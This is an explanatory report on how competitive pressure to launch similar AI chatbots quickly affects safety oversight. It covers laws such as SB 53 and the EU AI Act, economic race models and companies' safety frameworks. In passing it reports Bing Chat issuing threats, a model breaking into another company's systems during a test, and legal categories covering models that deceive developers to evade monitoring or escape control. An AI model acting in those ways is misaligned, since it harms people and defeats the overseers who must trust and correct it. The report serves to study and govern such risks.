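# Safety oversight when many similar AI chatbots launch quickly

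## What are these chatbots, and who checks them?

A general-purpose chatbot, or assistant, converses with its user and takes on almost any task that can be done in text, such as answering questions, drafting letters, writing code, or advising on health or money. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are close rivals. Companies in the United States and China now release new models within weeks, sometimes days, of one another. Many of these models are similar because their makers use similar data and methods, and some are built from the same earlier model. Safety oversight means finding out what a chatbot may do wrong, both before and after launch, and getting somebody to fix it. The companies do most of this work themselves, and outside testers, government bodies and courts do the rest.

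### The parts of a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to predict how a text will continue. The developer, the company that trains the model, makes it in two stages. First, it adjusts the weights until they predict the next fragment of text well across trillions of fragments from web pages, books and code. The result, called a base model, can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be more questions. In the second stage, people write good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces answers more like the ones they wrote or preferred. A chatbot's habit of refusing some requests, such as for help with a weapon, comes mostly from this second stage.

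The remaining parts don't change the model's weights. The system prompt gives the model written instructions before the user's first message, such as to act as a bank's help desk and give no investment advice. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests and replies and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web, run code, read files or send mail, so it can take mistaken actions as well as write bad replies. The interface is the app or website, with its warnings, age checks, memory settings and limits on conversation length.

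One company may control both a chatbot and the model it runs on, or several companies may share control. A deployer is a company that offers a product built on a model, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, while a bank that rents OpenAI's model for its help desk is only a deployer.

| Part | Developer runs its own chatbot | Deployer rents a model online | Deployer runs a downloaded model |
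|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Developer | Developer made it; deployer can alter it |
| Further training | Developer | Developer; sometimes the deployer adds a little | Developer, then deployer |
| System prompt | Developer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Filters | Developer | Developer; deployer can add more | Deployer, if it installs any |
| Tools | Developer | Mostly deployer | Deployer |
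| Interface | Developer | Deployer | Deployer |

The last column depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights alone don't make a model open source in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. Even so, once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, see how people use them or keep a filter in place.

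The division also affects what a safety test covers. A test of the bare model covers only the top two rows of the table. A test of the finished app covers all six, but only as the company had set them on the day of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable for what the systems do.

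### Four ways in which chatbots can be alike

Two chatbots may run on the same model. In March 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the paid version of ChatGPT both used OpenAI's GPT-4, with different system prompts, filters and tools. A fault in a shared model's weights is present in both products, though one company's filter may hide it.

A company may instead modify an open-weight model. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity further trained R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity left nearly everything else in the weights unchanged.

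Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In an early demonstration in March 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant. The new model learns from examples of the stronger model's behaviour and does not receive its weights, so it may pick up the skills but not the refusals if the examples contain few refusals. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its own R1 model, so a chatbot built on one of those derives from two developers' models.

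Companies that train their models separately can still end up with similar products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each make their own base models, but all three draw heavily on the public web, use variants of the same network design and rely on related methods of further training.

Outsiders can often establish that two products share a model, because the deployer announces it or the weights are available to compare. Distillation and overlapping training data are much harder to establish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave an average score of 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists training data among the major gaps. This is a problem for anyone worried about correlated failure, in which a fault tends to appear in several products together because they share models, data or methods. How far a test of one chatbot applies to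 another depends on what they share, and the public often does not know this.

### From one chatbot to many

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on November 30, 2022. Google, which had comparable models in-house, announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat the next day, ten weeks after ChatGPT. Both were fast followers, companies that release a comparable product soon after a rival's. Within days, Bing Chat was producing threats and declarations of love in long conversations. Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns, a change to the interface made when the public was already using the product. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain a week later, and Google renamed it Gemini in 2024.

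Open-weight models became serious competitors in July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2 on terms that let most companies use it commercially. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free model not far behind the best American ones.

Launches have since come closer together. According to a table of release dates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, three leading developers released models within eleven days in November 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on November 13, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on February 5, 2026. In April, Claude Opus 4.7, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 came out within a week of one another.

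### How fast the models change

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, needed a realistic rhythm for a simulation of the AI market and therefore measured one. They took scores from 2023 to 2026 on twenty benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and noted each date on which a developer beat its own previous best. The gap between such dates is their measure of pace. If a developer's models score 40 in January, 38 in March and 55 in May, the March model does not count and the gap is four months. They averaged the gaps for each developer on each benchmark. The median for each developer, in months, came out as follows:

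| Developer | Median months between new best scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 |
| xAI | 3.03 |
| Google | 3.58 |
| Meta | 4.75 |

These figures measure the time between improvements in benchmark scores, not between product launches. They omit releases that don't improve on any benchmark, as well as changes to a system prompt or filter. Meta's figure is less reliable than the others because its models appear on only nine of the twenty benchmarks. OpenAI's mean is 4.39 months, well above its median, which suggests that it went a long time without a new best score on a few benchmarks.

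According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, with four numbered versions in between, one of them a specialised coding model. The average gap between versions was about seven weeks, and two of the gaps were only four weeks. At that rate, a developer's staff must test the next version when the current one has been public for a month or two.

The other useful measure of pace is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which only their developers can run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. When the weights of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29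 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags than the one for Kimi. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity, where a freely available model might do particular damage. All these comparisons start from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, developers may have had the same ability in-house earlier, so the lag behind the laboratories' internal models is probably longer.

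Together, the estimates suggest that if a closed developer finds a dangerous ability in its new model and guards it with filters, a model with a similar ability may be available to download without those filters three to seven months later. This is a rough guide at best, because two models can have the same overall score but differ in a specific dangerous skill.

### One release and its checks

Suppose a large developer in California has trained a new model for its own chatbot. SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, now requires several of the steps that follow. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, includes the law's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

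The developer's own staff test the model first. They ask it about weapons and hacking, try to talk it out of its refusals, and give it simulated tasks to see whether it breaks rules. Their tests depend largely on the company's safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

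Next, the developer may invite outsiders to test the model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release. The developer usually decides who tests, for how long and with what access. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and to report how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer could meet the reporting requirement by truthfully stating that none did.

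Executives then decide whether to launch. Under SB 53 the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of that decision, but no state agency has to approve the result. (Governments do have some means of stopping or delaying a release, though not through this law.)

At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and known risks. SB 53 accepts a system card as the required disclosure if the developer publishes it before or at launch. Most outside experts therefore first read the test results after the public already has the model.

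After launch, the developer monitors its own servers for misuse and collects complaints from users. A deployer that rents the model sees little beyond its own customers' conversations. With an open-weight model, each company that runs a copy sees only how that copy is used, so no one can monitor all the copies.

The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within a fixed time, but the term is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage through specified routes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get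 around monitoring. A chatbot giving one person dangerous medical advice would normally not qualify.

The public learns about less serious incidents mostly from journalists and volunteers. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The database covers all kinds of AI and leans towards English-language news, so part of the rise may come from wider use and closer press attention.

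Courts and regulators handle the last step. Injured users, their families and state attorneys general can sue under ordinary law. California's Attorney General can also seek penalties for breaches of SB 53. In the European Union, any person can file a complaint with the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes two further channels, one for companies that build on another provider's model and one for whistleblowers.

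### The laws in December 2026

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer AI in the European Union, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattack, manipulation and loss of human control. Chatbots must now also make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according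 to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Providers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. That summer Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. More than 180 organisations have signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content.

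California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was enacted on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

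New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but gives private citizens no right to sue under the Act.

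Neither state law covers a company that only rents a model and builds a chatbot on it. The computing threshold may also exclude some fast followers that train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Epoch's GPT-5 estimate, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, also below the threshold. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most advanced class from 10^25 operations, which by these estimates would include GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

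California's legislators deliberately left smaller companies out of SB 53. They wrote in the bill's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but also that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the law's definitions need to change.

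## Why might competition make companies launch too early?

A company mostly decides for itself when to release a new chatbot, and its rivals' plans can push that decision either way. If it waits to run more tests, it may lose customers, but it may also see what goes wrong with a rival's product before releasing its own. Economists have built several models of when each effect is stronger, and a few researchers have paid people to play games that simulate the race to release. This work doesn't measure how often real companies cut corners, but it helps establish the conditions under which competition would push them to do so.

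### Two companies and two periods

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that have each finished an AI product and must decide when to release it. In the first period, each company either launches its product or holds it back for testing. By the end of that period, everyone knows whether a launched product is safe. The company keeps selling it if it is safe, and otherwise withdraws it and pays for some of the harm. A company that held back then uses its own test result and its rival's record to decide whether to launch in the second period.

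The model has six main quantities. The last column gives the values for the example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a product is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | What a company pays if its product proves unsafe | 4.5 |
| β | Chance that testing detects an unsafe product | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two companies' risks | 0 or 1 |
| k | Second-period market share of a company that launched first | 0.65 |
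| δ | Weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |

The unit of money is a monopolist's profit from a safe product in one period. Two companies that launch at the same time split the market equally. Profit and liability are proportional to market share, so each company earns ½ if its product is safe and pays L/2 if it isn't. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it misses an unsafe one with probability 1 − β.

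The correlation ρ represents how alike the products are. At ρ = 0 they fail independently, and at ρ = 1 either both are safe or both are unsafe. Two chatbots built on the same open-weight model would have a ρ near 1, at least for faults in the weights. The chance that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), so it rises with ρ even though each product's own risk, λ, stays the same.

The first-mover advantage is the extra market share a company gains by launching before its rival, and it equals the amount by which k exceeds one half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this advantage in AI. Users' conversations help a company improve its model, a better model helps its staff build the next one, and people are reluctant to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. They also cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who think the data advantage may be weak where rivals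 can get the same data or where more data soon stops helping.

### Launching at a loss

With the values in the table, a company that has the first-period market to itself expects to lose money in that period. It earns 1 with probability 0.8 and pays 4.5 with probability 0.2, so its expected profit is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Without a rival, it would wait, because a free, perfect test would show whether the product is safe.

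Now suppose that there is a rival and that the rival waits. To find the gain from launching first, compare what the company earns in the second period after launching early with what it earns after waiting. If its own product is unsafe, it earns nothing in the second period either way. If only its own product is safe, it has the whole market either way. The early launch makes a difference only when both products are safe, because the company then keeps a share k of the market instead of one half. Its total gain from going first is therefore

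(1 − λ) − λL + δ × Pr(both safe) × (k − ½).

The first two terms add up to the expected first-period loss of 0.1. If the risks are independent, both products are safe with probability 0.64, so the extra market share is worth 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.096. The gain from launching is then −0.004, and the company does slightly better by waiting. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe with probability 0.8, so the extra share is worth 0.12 and the gain is +0.02. The company then launches because it expects the extra share to more than make up for the first-period loss.

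Similarity between products can add to the pressure to launch early, because a head start is only valuable if the competitor's product survives. A company with a safe product knows that a similar rival product is safe too, whereas a different one has a fair chance of failing its safety test and leaving the market free.

The full payoffs in Choi and colleagues' model give the same differences, but they also include the case in which the rival launches.

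| | Independent risks (ρ = 0) | Identical risks (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.480 each | 0.400 each |
| One launches, one waits | 0.476 for the first, 0.384 for the other | 0.420 for the first, 0.280 for the other |
| Both launch | 0.430 each | 0.350 each |

In the right-hand column, a company earns more by launching early whether its rival waits (0.420 against 0.400) or launches early too (0.350 against 0.280). Both companies therefore launch early and earn 0.350 each, although each would earn 0.400 if they both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

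Both companies could still launch in the left-hand column, despite the figure of −0.004. If each expects the other to wait, both wait. But if a company expects its rival to launch, it does better by launching too (0.430 versus 0.384). The two would then share the first-period market, so each would bear only half of the expected loss, while a company that stayed out would still lose market share later. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. The worse one is described in the paper as a race driven by fear of missing out. In this example, once ρ passes one sixth, greater similarity removes the outcome in which both wait, so the products need not be very alike.

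The figures also make the companies nearly indifferent between launching early and waiting, so a small change can alter their decision. Product similarity affects that decision only at intermediate values of L. Both companies would launch early if L were 4.3 and wait if it were 5.5, however similar or different their products were.

### Waiting for the other company to go first

When tests are imperfect, similarity between products can instead give a company a reason to delay its launch. A launch reveals something that testing might miss, and if two products are alike, it reveals it about both. A company may therefore prefer to let its rival launch first.

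Suppose the products are identical in their risks, each is unsafe with probability 0.25, and testing catches four unsafe products in five. The other values stay the same. According to the paper's formulas, a company that launches alone earns about 0.11, while its rival, which waits, earns about 0.26. The rival enters only if the first product turns out to be safe, so it never pays liability. If both launch, each earns about 0.19. If both wait, each earns about 0.17, because some unsafe products pass the tests and reach the market in the second period.

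Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company launches early. Both would have earned more if they had launched early together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient from the companies' point of view, not necessarily the public's. They also find that if an unsafe product does very serious harm to society, and the two periods count about equally, the public is best off when neither company launches in the first period, as happens here.

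For the general case, with imperfect tests and partial similarity, the paper sets L and δ to 1 and varies the risk. Above a risk of about 73%, neither company launches early, whether they compete or coordinate. Up to that point, a race to the bottom can occur at lower risks and insufficient entry at higher ones. Greater similarity makes a race more likely at the lower risks, and generally makes free-riding on the rival's launch more likely at the higher ones. As tests improve, however, each problem in most cases first becomes more likely and then less likely.

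These results need some caution because, with L = 1, the analysis covers only products that are more likely than not to be unsafe. Few companies would admit to considering such a launch. The two examples above use lower risks and higher liability, but each relies on a special case: one assumes perfect tests, and the other assumes identical products.

### What liability can correct

A company that decides alone when to launch ignores two things: the harm it does not pay for, and the benefit to users beyond what they pay. Let D be the total harm to society from an unsafe product, L the part of that harm the company pays for, and C the benefit to consumers from a safe product, in the same units as profit. Choi and colleagues show that the two omissions cancel out when L = D/(1 + C).

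Suppose a safe chatbot is worth as much to its users as to the company, so C = 1, and an unsafe one does harm of 9. The right liability is then 4.5, half of the harm. A company liable for the full 9 would be too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but collect only half of the benefit.

The first example has exactly this liability, and the companies with identical products still race. Society's expected loss from an early launch is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2, and the two companies together lose 0.1. The rule gives the two companies together the same interest in waiting as the public has, but each still wants to take customers from the other. In that example, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does only if L exceeds 5.2. To find such a figure, a legislature would need to estimate D, C and the strength of the first-mover advantage.

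Weakening the first-mover advantage would also stop the race. With identical products and L at 4.5, waiting is always better if the first company can expect to keep less than about 56% of the market. When fast followers build on a rival's methods or outputs, the chatbots become more alike, which raises ρ and encourages racing. But if followers can match a new chatbot within weeks, its maker may keep little of its lead, which lowers k and discourages racing. Nobody has measured ρ or k for the real market, so it is unclear which effect is larger there.

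One of the paper's own proposals has the same problem. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers cheap alternatives to the first mover's product. They also want policies that make AI systems less alike. A popular open-weight model could provide those alternatives but make AI systems more alike if many companies built their products on it. Where governments can't do much to change either the first-mover advantage or the similarity of products, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act.

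### When a disaster would ruin everyone

In the model so far, a company with a safe product benefits when its rival fails, because it then has the market to itself. Other models concern a disaster large enough to harm every company.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known model of this kind of competition. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each decides once how careful to be, and care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Having more teams can raise the danger, and so can greater hostility between them. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. A team that knows it has a close rival has a definite reason to give up some safety, because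 it no longer has to guess whether doing so would gain it anything.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of the money goes into speed and the chance of disaster rises. Past a certain number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the companies, but they keep racing. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a company would suffer from the disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

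A company in this position would welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. So executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in the race need not be acting out of public spirit, Bueno de Mesquita points out. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. More money per company always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on the number of companies. UChicago Harris notes that when there are few competitors, extra resources may let each one spend more on safety.

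Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies could hold back without any government rule. In their model, each company can see the other's progress and change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

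If this risk is low, the only equilibrium of the main kind studied is for both companies to race. (In an equilibrium, neither company would gain by changing its strategy alone.) If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. In between, both patterns are possible, much as in the race driven by fear of missing out. For a rough idea of scale using the formulas, suppose that two evenly matched companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. Both companies would then gain more from keeping pace with safety research than from racing if the risk of disaster from racing were equivalent to more than about 5% a year. Even above that level, both may race if each expects the other to.

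Most chatbot faults, such as one assistant's bad medical advice, don't end other companies' profits. The model therefore implies that shared fear would do little to keep companies from launching products with ordinary faults. A scandal that led governments to restrict all chatbots would be closer to the kind of disaster the model assumes.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information made things worse. The results differ because teams that choose their level of safety only once can use the information only to judge how much safety to give up, whereas companies that can react to each other can also use it to notice when a rival speeds up and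 do the same. Expecting that response gives each company a reason not to speed up first.

A fourth model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), covers three AI laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if they follow the common rule that is best for all three. Gan took the 18 months as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced it. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on the same scenario's assumption that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

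The model's comparisons are more useful than its dates. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow only partly. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open releases fall well short of this, since they come late and leave much out. The model also implies that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

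| Model | Companies | What each decides | Chances to react to rivals | Who loses in a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Two | When to launch a finished product | One, after the first period | The public and the company responsible |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Two or more | How careful to be | None | Everyone |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | How to divide its budget between speed and safety | None | Everyone |
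| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | How fast to develop | At any moment | Both companies |
| Gan | Three in the main case | How much computing power to put into research | None | All the laboratories |

Only the first of these models is about launching a product. The others are about developing far more powerful systems, and they apply to a chatbot release by analogy.

### People playing the race

All five models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other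 player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2 for taking part. But the winner could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. A player who came second always kept the earnings from the rounds.

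Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and it had a much larger proportion of South Africans. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other personal details, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

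After finding little effect of risk, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would play Unsafe next were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other variables the analysis included.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, perhaps because Unsafe moves had put them ahead. The expected pattern appears when the analysis separates cases by what the players had just done. When both had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. The p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if none existed, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 in a version that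 left out each player's first move. Because the result depends on that choice and nobody planned the analysis beforehand, the effect is still a hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish cause and effect. They also note that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. They add that an Unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it, whereas much of the worry about early launches is about harm to others. Playing for a few pounds against a stranger also leaves out nearly everything that surrounds a real launch, such as lawyers, a safety team and a reputation to lose.

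### Language models playing the same game

Both researchers also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race in place of people. All the models had the same rules and payments, but over the first five rounds GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose it 56% of the time, and individual people varied much more than repeated runs of any one model.

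The researchers warn against treating these numbers as a measure of how safe each model is, since a model may choose a move without understanding the game. They checked this with a small model from Alibaba, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected earnings. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%.

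Other races had three to five players. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its moves when leading and 33% when last, as the falling-behind account predicts. When instructed to act as an executive who liked risk, it showed the opposite pattern, choosing Unsafe in 63% of its moves when leading and 50% when last. Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

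These findings bear on how much incentives alone can explain, but they are not evidence about companies. The simplified theory that Fernández Domingos and Han used as a benchmark predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and almost never when it is 90%. Neither people nor language models came close to that pattern.

### Assumptions behind the early-launch result

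Choi and colleagues assume that a company can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That is roughly true of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, but not of an open-weight model. If the company in the first example had to pay for the same harm again in the second period, its expected liability would double from 0.9 to 1.8, and launching early would not make sense. But a developer that expected others to bear the cost of later misuse would find an open release just as attractive as before, even though the danger to the public would be greater.

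The model also assumes that an unsafe product does its harm in the same period it launches, and that everyone sees the harm. Some chatbot faults take longer to appear. An assistant may gradually make some users dependent on it, or fail only on rare kinds of request. A company that waited a few weeks would then learn little from its rival's launch, so it would have less reason to wait.

The three releases within eleven days in November 2025 left the companies almost no time to learn from one another, which makes them simultaneous launches in the model's terms. Simultaneous launches aren't necessarily a race to the bottom, because in the model a company that expects to make money from the first period onwards launches at once even without a rival. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether a launch was reckless or reasonable.

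In the models of a shared disaster, more competitors generally mean more danger, although Gan finds that each laboratory may put less into research as others join, if every laboratory adds its own risk. Choi and colleagues solve their model only for two companies, and adding more could make early launches more or less likely. The first company to launch would have more rivals to take customers from, but with ten companies, each could also hope that one of the other nine would launch first and reveal the risk.

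Finally, the companies in this model choose when to launch but not how much to spend on making the product safe. Its authors call adding that choice the natural next step. Each company also launches only one product, whereas a developer that releases a new version every seven weeks faces the same decision several times a year, against rivals who remember what it did last time.

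## Do companies' safety rules depend on what rivals do?

Several developers' safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a provision that makes the company's precautions depend on what other companies do. Most of these clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. A chatbot that helps people plan cyberattacks adds a lot of risk compared with a baseline of no AI, but it may seem to add very little if the baseline includes a rival that already offers the same help.

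Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models with competitors' models, openly or by implication. Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely with a competitor as the baseline. The researchers point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

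### The clauses compared

Of the companies' safety rules, OpenAI's most plainly permits weaker safeguards in response to a rival. Under the "marginal risk" section of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a model with that capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

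OpenAI has kept this framework in use while preparing to replace it. In May 2026, it published a separate document for regulators and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced a rewrite, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The reasons it gave concerned its own models. One had broken into another company's systems during a test, and another, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

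In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind writes that some precautions reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The company may also accept weaker security for a model that lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. In the February 2025 version, it wrote more bluntly that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

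Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this makes a model's rating depend on what rival models can do. If two companies' models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither is critical, because the attack could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Both Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions of their frameworks in 2026, which may word these provisions differently.

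Anthropic's current clauses instead commit the company to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. They appear in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current on Anthropic's website on December 2. Two of the three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

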